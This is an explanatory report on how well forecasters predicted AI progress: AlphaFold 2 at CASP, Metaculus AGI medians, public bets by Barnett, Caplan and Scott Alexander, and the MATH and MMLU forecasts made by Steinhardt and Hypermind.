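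| Latest data | Assumed gain per round | Projected average for 2020 | AlphaFold 2 scored higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 (average since 2012) | 60 | 25 |
| 2016 | 18 (latest round only) | 76 | 9 |
| 2018 | 10 (earlier average) | 68 | 17 |
| 2018 | 18 (latest round only) | 76 | 9 |

The slow trend would have reached 85 in about 2025 if started from the 2016 score, or in early 2024 from the 2018 score. A forecaster who also gave weight to the flat decade would have been further off. Extrapolating from the best-entry figures works better. Adding another 12.8 points to the 2018 figure of 65.7 gives 78.5, which is only 6 or 7 points too low.

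But a straight line doesn't account for the ceiling near 90, and the last points before a ceiling are usually the hardest to gain. Between 2016 and 2018, the best entries closed about a third of the distance to 90 (12.8 of 37.1 points). Closing a third of the remaining distance by 2020 would have brought the score to 74. The best entries closed about four-fifths of it, so the jump was more unusual than the table suggests. These figures are precise to within a few points at best, because the average difficulty of the proteins varies from round to round.

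### Forecasts dated before November 2020

AlQuraishi's essay, written just after the 2018 meeting, contains the main dated forecast. He wrote that if the trend continued with AlphaFold included, the field might reach an average score of about 85 in two more rounds, or four years, and could then call the problem solved for the overall fold. He also called a solution "conceivable within ~5 years". But he saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new conceptual breakthroughs, and he worried that people had left the meeting a bit too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

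The milestone came after one round instead of two, so his date was about two years late, a small error compared with those in the forecasts for Go. He gave no probability, so the forecast has no Brier score. He also thought about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from simple ideas that academic groups could copy fairly quickly. He did better on this point, as other groups had passed AlphaFold's 2018 performance by 2020.

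CASP's organisers were more cautious. In October 2019 Kryshtafovych and colleagues expected further progress from deep learning, but wrote that "we are still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". Thirteen months later, predictions reached that accuracy for most of the test proteins. They had given no date, though, so it is unclear how many years they meant by "a long way".

In 2008 the contest's organisers added a category for refining rough models because they expected methods based on data to hit a limit and thought only simulating the forces between atoms could reach atomic accuracy. AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy without a refinement step, and in 2020 no refined model came close to matching it.

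Few other forecasts are on record. automatic-ally estimated that about two more gains the size of AlphaFold's would bring the score to 100. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind's Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* estimated in July 2019 that reliably reaching 85 would take about four years. The first drew on AlQuraishi's essay and the second seems to repeat it, so neither is independent. Metaculus has hosted a question on protein folding, but it is unclear whether any of its forecasts predate the result. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers had no question about proteins.

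The evidence from before the event that the result was a surprise consists of one essay with a conditional date and one sentence with no date. In their 2021 report, the organisers introduced the new trend line with the word "Astonishingly". Their surprise is believable given what they had written in 2019, but we can't tell from it what year they would have predicted.

### How AlphaFold 2 differed from AlphaFold

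The 2018 system worked in two stages. First, a neural network of the kind used on photographs used data on related proteins to estimate, for every pair of amino acids, how likely each possible distance between them was. DeepMind turned these estimates into a formula that measured the mismatch between them and a proposed shape, and a standard optimisation routine then adjusted the chain to minimise that mismatch. The network had no part in the second stage, so DeepMind could not use errors in the finished shape to train it.

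Academic groups already had much of this. Jinbo Xu's group had independently begun predicting distances. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, still predicted only whether two amino acids touched, but had a far more sophisticated routine for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold if the groups had not worked in secret between rounds. He thought DeepMind in 2018 was perhaps one round ahead of others working in the same direction.

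AlphaFold 2 was a larger departure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues list four changes that DeepMind presented in 2020:

- The network went on to produce the three-dimensional coordinates itself, where the old one had stopped at distances.
- Attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input matter to which others, replaced the image-processing layers.
- DeepMind built facts about proteins into the network, such as the geometry of chemical bonds.
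- The network estimated its own error at each position in the chain, and the estimates were very accurate.

An extrapolation could not account for these changes, and the quantities a forecaster could have tracked hardly moved. Better contact prediction had driven the gains of 2016 and 2018, but the contest's separate scores for it did not improve between 2018 and 2020 (the organisers suspect that groups had switched their effort to distances). AlQuraishi had pointed out that laboratories were not publishing new structures at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data wouldn't help. Earlier methods had also needed many related sequences, but among the hard proteins of 2020, accuracy no longer fell when there were few. DeepMind still found some loss of accuracy below about 30 sequences in its own, larger test.

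It is less clear than with AlphaGo how much of the result was due to money and hardware. The organisers thought the academic groups together probably had more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had divided them among competing teams.

### Was the problem solved?

CASP co-founder John Moult said in late 2020 that "in some sense, the problem is solved", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. The CASP organisers' 2021 paper limited the claim to single protein chains that settle into one stable shape.

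The claim has held up in that form. Scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that, for most proteins, predictions already match the measured shapes as closely as measurement error allows. The exceptions are mostly large proteins. Of the 21 targets on which the best entry scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

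Some biologists object that "the protein folding problem" also means explaining how the chain gets from loose to folded, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't do. That is a fair point about the phrase, though CASP had always tested the final shape. A broader reading of "solved" runs into more trouble, because most proteins work in groups, change shape, or bind to other molecules:

- **Complexes of several proteins.** There was little progress in 2020, but the organisers wrote in 2021 that this barrier was likely to fall next. The main score for how well predicted proteins fit together nearly doubled in 2022. In 2024 the median was about 0.8 out of 1, probably still short of experimental accuracy, and three of eight complexes involving antibodies or similar molecules came out poorly.
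- **RNA**, a related kind of molecule. In 2024 deep learning was no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known.
- **Molecules with several shapes.** The assessors counted five partial successes among ten targets in 2024, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was highly accurate.

The organisers were therefore right that predictions of complexes would improve, and the big gain came within about a year. The next evidence is due from CASP17. The organisers planned to post its results on 29 November 2026, according to a notice on the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *The CASP13 Meeting* page.

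### Drug discovery

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein, so more accurate predictions of protein shapes ought to help chemists design them. The 2021 report said there would be "obvious implications for drug design" if new methods for predicting how such molecules bind were as effective as their makers claimed. AlQuraishi had been more sceptical in 2018, writing that a designer needs the pocket to be accurate to about 1 Å and that it was unclear whether there had been any detectable progress towards that.

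CASP tested this in 2024 with data from the drug companies Roche and Idorsia on 228 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule more accurately than any competing group, with a median error of just over 1 Å. About half its predictions were therefore good enough for a chemist by the organisers' standard. The mean error was nearly 2 Å because some predictions failed badly. The test was fairly easy, since the proteins were well-known drug targets and similar molecules had often appeared in public data. The organisers cite another study in which methods of this type did much worse on unfamiliar pairs.

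Chemists also need to know how tightly a molecule binds, and the programs predicted this poorly. The best ranking of molecules by binding strength had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is chance. Ignoring ties, it put (1 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 71% of pairs in the right order. The predictions did not improve when the organisers gave participants the measured structures and let them try again, so the lack of an accurate structure was not what limited the programs at this step.

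These tests don't measure whether new drugs reach patients sooner. A molecule that binds well still needs years of laboratory work and trials. The 2021 statement cannot be scored as a forecast because it had no deadline and no measure of speed. The benefit to laboratories that measure protein shapes is easier to see, since in 2020 they used AlphaFold 2's predictions to work out four structures in the contest and correct a mistake in a fifth.

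## 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, image generators and GPT-4 move expectations

AlphaGo and AlphaFold could each do only one task, playing Go and predicting protein shapes respectively. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020, could attempt almost any task described in writing. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a modest kind of general AI moved from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Most people who had bet money on slower progress lost it.

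### One model for many tasks

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable settings, over a hundred times as many as OpenAI's previous model, and OpenAI trained it on a large part of the public web. Earlier models usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples typed above the question, without any change to its settings. For example, if the text gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely next word is the French for the fourth. The same approach worked, though unreliably, for sums, quizzes and short pieces of code.

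GPT-4 was much more dependable at this kind of work and could also take images as input. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom tenth for the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

A better general model improves performance on essays, exams, translation and code at the same time, so one release could change many forecasts. In mid-2022 AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers. Within months, as Planned Obsolescence points out, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had reached milestones that respondents expected to take years, such as writing a high-school history essay. By 2023, a forecaster's answers to many separate questions about language tasks depended mostly on how good they expected the next model to be.

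### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general AI" in January 2020. The criteria in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* require one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test like WinoGrande;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
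- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be able to explain its own work, so joining four specialised programs doesn't count. Many people would expect more than this from "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), as a commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) said.

A second question, on the "first general AI system", opened in August 2020, three months after GPT-3, so it has no median from before GPT-3. It also requires the system to show expertise in many fields, have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car, and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine.

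| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Around the start of April 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| About 19 April 2022 | 2033 | – |
| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
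| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the figures for early 2020, spring 2023 and a year before GPT-4. Most of the other figures from before GPT-4 come from commenters on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The fall to 2033 comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, as quoted in New Savanna (2022).

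The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 18 years closer around the time of GPT-3. But only about 20 people had answered the question at first, so a few new forecasters could have shifted the median a lot. The date then moved 15 years further away while OpenAI released no successor. One commenter, Greg Colbourn, wondered whether the lack of a GPT-4 announcement explained this second shift.

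More than half of the fall from 2042 to 2026 happened within about two weeks in April 2022, eleven months before GPT-4 was released. That month Google announced PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions. Forecasters had already made most of the change in expectations before GPT-4, though GPT-4 gets much of the credit for it. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put weakly general AI "a little over two years" away.

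Samotsvety (2023), a smaller and more stable forecasting group, changed its forecasts less. It had previously given a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. In January 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, its figures were only slightly higher. Almost the same people took part both times, so this change, unlike the one on Metaculus, doesn't mostly reflect new participants.

In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a revised forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020 she had given a median of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036. Her new median was about 2040, and her chance by 2036 had risen to 35%. She gave continued progress in deep learning as one reason. But she also adopted a more specific and somewhat lower bar for "transformative" and changed assumptions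 in her model, so the ten-year shift can't be attributed to AI progress alone.

### What a change in the median can show

A large revision shows that forecasters learned something they hadn't expected or that different people are now forecasting, but not that the new date is right. A rational forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because someone who is sure they will raise a probability next month already has reason to raise it today. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* described a version of this argument, that people who knew about GPT-3 had no reason to be startled by its successors. The commenter replied that most people had learned what the technology could do only when the public got access to it.

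Median dates can drift without anyone making a mistake, however. Suppose a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any year. The chance that it is still ahead after t years is 0.9ᵗ, and the median is the point at which this equals one half:

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years.

After each year without the milestone, the same calculation again gives 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later.

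This is consistent with the rule against predictable drift, which applies to the probability of a fixed event. The chance of success within five years starts at 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. After one year, there is a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived and a 90% chance that it hasn't, in which case the chance for the remaining four years is 34.4%. The average is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4% ≈ 41%,

the same as before.

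The effect matters for the latest Metaculus figures. At the end of August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. The question was still open on that day, which rules out that 36%. Half of the remaining 64% is 32%, so the new median should be the date by which forecasters had originally given a 68% chance (36 + 32), roughly mid-2029. The actual median on 26 July was 23 August 2028.

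Forecasters therefore moved their date by 16 months, but less than the wait alone would have justified. The later date doesn't show that they had become more pessimistic about AI, and they may have become slightly more optimistic. (The even spread is a simplification, and the membership of the crowd keeps changing.)

The passage of time alone can't explain every change in the median. In February 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. Six months later, after some 240 more forecasters had joined, it was July 2032. A 27-month delay in six months must partly reflect changed opinions or new participants. The same is true of the rise from 2032 to 2047 in little more than a year, which a 14-year fall then reversed. Swings that large suggest that the crowd overreacted at least once, or that its median was based on too few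 people.

A person's forecast dates can also change by very different amounts depending on the definition of AGI. Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI, wrote that over two years his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

### Seven milestones, and two takers

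In April 2022, as the Metaculus median was falling, Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid progress. They were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance of dangerously capable AI within three to seven years. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones. They would bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, or at 3 to 1 in their favour that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2030.

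| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Guessing gives 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or one needing $1 billion of hardware | The computation used was doubling every six months, so 3.5 more years of the trend would be enough |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
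| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at close to human speed | He still thought they were right |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime, so the bar was low |

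Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet at $500 each. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500.

The even-odds bet could have been a bad one for Barnett and Besiroglu even if each of the seven milestones was unlikely. If the milestones had been independent and equally likely, a 23% chance of each would have made it about as likely as not that at least two happened. They weren't independent, since four of them tested language models on knowledge, mathematics or code, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

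Critics said the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to challenge. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably refuse a bet worth taking only if a related event was more than 50% likely. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. Others said that money is worth little to a winner who expects a catastrophe. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at its odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. The terms are therefore weaker evidence of his median forecast than the size of the stakes suggests.

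In June 2022, after a model's score on MATH jumped, Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He looked through the problems and found many of them simple. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, and both men paid.

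Neither bet had reached its deadline, and Barnett thought he hadn't technically lost yet. He doubted that GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Later results suggest that the concession was right. AI systems passed 90% on MATH and reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad before the end of 2025, so Barnett and Besiroglu would very probably have lost both the 2026 bet and the longer one.

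### Bryan Caplan's exams

By January 2023 Barnett had begun betting in the other direction. ChatGPT had just received a D on a labour economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) wrote that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that he saw no good reason to make an exception for AI.

Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029 and grade the answers as if a student had written them. The AI gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A minus on at least five. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid his in advance, on terms adjusted for expected inflation. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok against a flawed exam or an unfair grade. If Tabarrok throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

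GPT-4 took the original exam about three months after the bet began and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was an A. That would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wrote this after seeing the result, but his willingness to bet supports his account.

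GPT-4 got 10 out of 10 on each of two questions about what a named economist had argued, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing mechanics without improving their work would raise their wages, which needed only basic supply and demand. Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, though friends assured him it hadn't. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90 on a second, different exam, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

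In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by contrast, a University of Rochester economist reported that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from his second-year course. Barnett had also given GPT-4 an A when he marked Caplan's exam himself, but he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he wasn't yet sure it could win the bet.

Caplan didn't concede. He gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck, which is about right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam:

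1 − (0.9⁶ + 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1) ≈ 11%.

In February 2025 a Manifold market gave him a 7% chance, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is more than two years away. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Bet On It, 2026), Caplan acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he took a new bet that the world will survive until 2030.

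### Scott Alexander's five pictures

DALL-E 2 often produced the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly "compositionality". In 2022 Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a few months of research would fix most such problems. A reader, Vitor, thought these systems lacked something fundamental. He added that two years earlier Alexander had wrongly expected language models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

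In June 2022 they bet $100 at even odds on five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven perched on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak;
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- as a 3D image, an astronaut in space with a fox in his arms, the fox wearing lipstick;
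- in pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral, holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen agreed to judge any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Because Imagen did not generate images of people, he had replaced them with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer because, he argued, the substitution had made that prompt harder.

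Readers and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus wrote that nobody had publicly shown a machine that could relate sentences to their parts as well as a five-year-old. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture, but the workers split five to five on the llama, whose "bell" looked more like a globe. None thought the robot looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and listed it among his mistakes.

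| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement that he had won |

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full history of the bet. Alexander won, but his original guess of a few months was too optimistic. Even if we accept the December 2024 score, models took two and a half years to meet the terms.

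Other forecasters made a similar mistake. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), the crowd gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, Surge AI's chief executive, by the end of 2023. None did, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.81. The rulings were strict, and DALL-E 3 was only one prompt short, but the forecasters knew who would judge and had seen his company's earlier verdict. They overpredicted progress less than two years after the MATH contestants had underpredicted it by a wide margin.

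Alexander's win on five fixed prompts doesn't mean that AI has mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but rejected the broader claim. Alexander himself found a harder prompt that 4o couldn't get quite right. It asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key.

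### Video

The 2016 survey had no question about making pictures or video from text. Its closest task was to watch a short video of a scene and produce a realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle, such as a walk through a house by another route. The median forecast under the first wording was ten years, or mid-2026.

That forecast was probably a few years too late. In 2020 researchers in California introduced neural radiance fields, a method that learns a still scene from dozens of photographs and then draws it from new viewpoints. By 2023 improved versions could produce a smooth tour of a whole house. The photographs can be frames from a video, so the method fits the task well if the first video shows every part of the scene that the second one needs.

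Making a video from a single photograph is a different problem, because the model has to invent whatever the camera didn't see. Progress was slow at first and then very quick. After Meta and Google showed their first text-to-video systems in autumn 2022, the blog Nintil described the technology as in its infancy and asked whether AI would produce a Hollywood-quality blockbuster within five years. In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, which could make clips of up to a minute and animate a still image. By July 2025 Google's Gemini app could turn a user's photograph into an eight-second clip with sound. A feature film is still much harder to make than a short clip, because the same characters and places have to stay consistent for two hours. Nintil's five-year period ends in late 2027.

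## 2021 to 2025: The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Forecasters in Steinhardt's August 2021 contest gave probability distributions for fixed dates, which made their forecasts about language models unusually complete. They badly underpredicted the first year's progress on MATH and MMLU. People who forecast the same tests again in mid-2022 did much better, though some guessed slightly too high on MATH.

### What the tests ask

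Here is an invented problem in the style of MATH: How many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 but not by 5? There are 333 multiples of 3 below 1,000, and 66 of them are also multiples of 5, so the answer is 267. The program must produce the number itself, and a mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. A Berkeley doctoral student solved about 75% of the problems, and a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved about 90%.

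MMLU covers 57 subjects. An economics question in the style of MMLU might be: "When a central bank sells government bonds to commercial banks, does the money supply (A) rise, (B) fall, (C) stay the same, or (D) rise and then fall?" The answer is B.

In 2021, MATH looked much harder than MMLU. The best score was 6.9%, and the test's creators had found that bigger models did only slightly better than small ones. They concluded that substantial progress would need new methods. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond AI's abilities.

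### The 2021 contest

Steinhardt's group commissioned the forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. Each of four benchmarks had a $5,000 prize pool for forecasts for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with larger prizes for the later dates. The contest stayed open until the end of September 2021.

The other two benchmarks tested vision. In Something Something V2, a program watches a short video of a person handling an object and has to name the action. The fourth benchmark tests robustness by having a program classify small CIFAR-10 pictures that an adversary has altered slightly to fool it.

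| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The two vision results were towards the edges of the forecasters' distributions, but still had a reasonable probability. The MATH and MMLU results were far out in the upper tails. The forecasters weren't too cautious about everything, since they expected more progress on robustness than researchers achieved.

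In December 2021, little more than two months after the contest closed, DeepMind's language model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, already above the median forecast for June 2022. Its successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022. On MATH, the record stayed at about 7% until that summer.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva, a Google language model announced on the day of the deadline, set the new MATH record. Steinhardt explained the result in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), written less than three weeks later.

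Google started with PaLM, its general language model from April 2022, and trained it further on technical papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google kept the formulas, which programs that collect web text had often removed. The extra text was about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data.

Minerva also wrote out intermediate steps before answering, because its prompt contained a few worked solutions. Researchers call this technique chain-of-thought prompting. In the divisibility problem above, the model would write down 333 and 66 before subtracting, so it wouldn't have to produce 267 in one go. The technique had typically raised PaLM's scores by 5 to 25 points on other tests, and by 40 on a set of easier word problems.

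Finally, Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. This kind of voting can work even when most attempts are wrong. If 30 of 100 attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than ten times, the right answer is still the most common. Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's score.

Model size mattered less than these methods. The largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters (adjustable settings), scored about 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion.

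Without voting, Minerva would have scored about 34%, still far above 12.7%. But the only MATH results the contestants could see came from models that answered once, without chain-of-thought prompting. To predict such a score, they would have had to allow for methods that nobody had yet tried on the test.

A jump of this size had happened before on LAMBADA, a test in which a program supplies the last word of a passage. The best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced the test. This suggests that the forecasters should have given very high scores more than a tiny probability, though one example picked afterwards doesn't show that 50% on MATH was likely.

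### Other forecasts for MATH

Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, later estimated how much Hypermind's limit on the width of distributions had affected his forecasts. He thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain some of the MMLU error, but it explains little of the MATH error.

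Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety, chosen for its good record and interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3%, reached in 2022, was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than this by 2026. Low pay and awkward software can't account for this underestimate, since Samotsvety received that fee and used software that allowed any distribution.

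How machine-learning researchers would have done is less clear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underpredicted progress even more than the contestants, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that researchers' calibration had improved by the second year. Both claims have little support. No group of researchers had registered forecasts in 2021, so there is no first-year calibration to compare with the second year's.

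The closest thing to a dated expert forecast is Steinhardt's August 2021 reaction to the contest. The contestants' median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which astonished him. He wrote that his own estimate would have been very uncertain, but that even the top of his range might not have included 50%. This is good evidence that one well-informed researcher was more pessimistic than the contestants. He thought most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did, but this was only his impression.

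### Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group making new forecasts for June 2023, and he published them with his reasoning. He tried several approaches to the MATH forecast.

He began with the trend. The record had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3%, which he calculated as 2.9 points a month. At that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. But progress on a benchmark usually slows after a big early jump, so he assumed it would be 60% as fast:

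50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71%.

Next he estimated the chance of no significant progress on MATH. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced a language model with record scores across many tests, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e⁻¹·⁷ ≈ 18%. After allowing for papers specifically about mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

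He also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated what each might add. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, he expected a gain of 21 points, which again gave 71%. He then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus median was 74%. His 80% interval was 55% to 90%.

The record on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%, the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. OpenAI researchers set it with a version of GPT-4 they had trained further on step-by-step solutions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared his list with what he thought had produced the gain.

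| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Steinhardt's estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among answers | 8 points, perhaps up to 25 | None that counted |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
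| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More general training data | Overlooked | 2 |

His estimates for 2023 add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual gain of 19.3. They are guesses, since OpenAI hadn't said how large GPT-4 was or what text it was trained on.

The table shows that Steinhardt anticipated the right kinds of improvement, but his total was close partly because some errors cancelled out. OpenAI found a better way to choose among answers, which added about ten points, but it had trained that system on data the contest's rules excluded. In the extra training, OpenAI also used only 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text, compared with Google's 26 billion. Steinhardt hadn't considered that a new model might be worse than Minerva in some respects, but the gains from size and chain-of-thought reasoning made up for this.

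His MMLU forecast began with a calculation. Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, scoring 75.0% to Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would therefore gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19 ÷ 57 = 6.7 points,

and reach 74.2% on the whole test without any new idea. He thought there was about a 65% chance that somebody would build one. Past progress of about 1.2 points a month, slowed by a quarter, would add another 10.8 points and bring the score to 85%. A list of smaller improvements suggested 79%. He settled on a median of 82%, with a 50% interval of 77% to 89%.

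GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, which was the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. He had expected most of the gain to come from better general models, and it did. GPT-4 got this score after seeing five example questions, without chain-of-thought prompting or the ability to look things up. Steinhardt had also expected better prompting to contribute, and he counted that as a near miss because the methods existed but nobody had published an MMLU result with them.

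### How the groups compared

Steinhardt could compare himself with two crowds that had forecast the same scores. The medians below date from July 2022.

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

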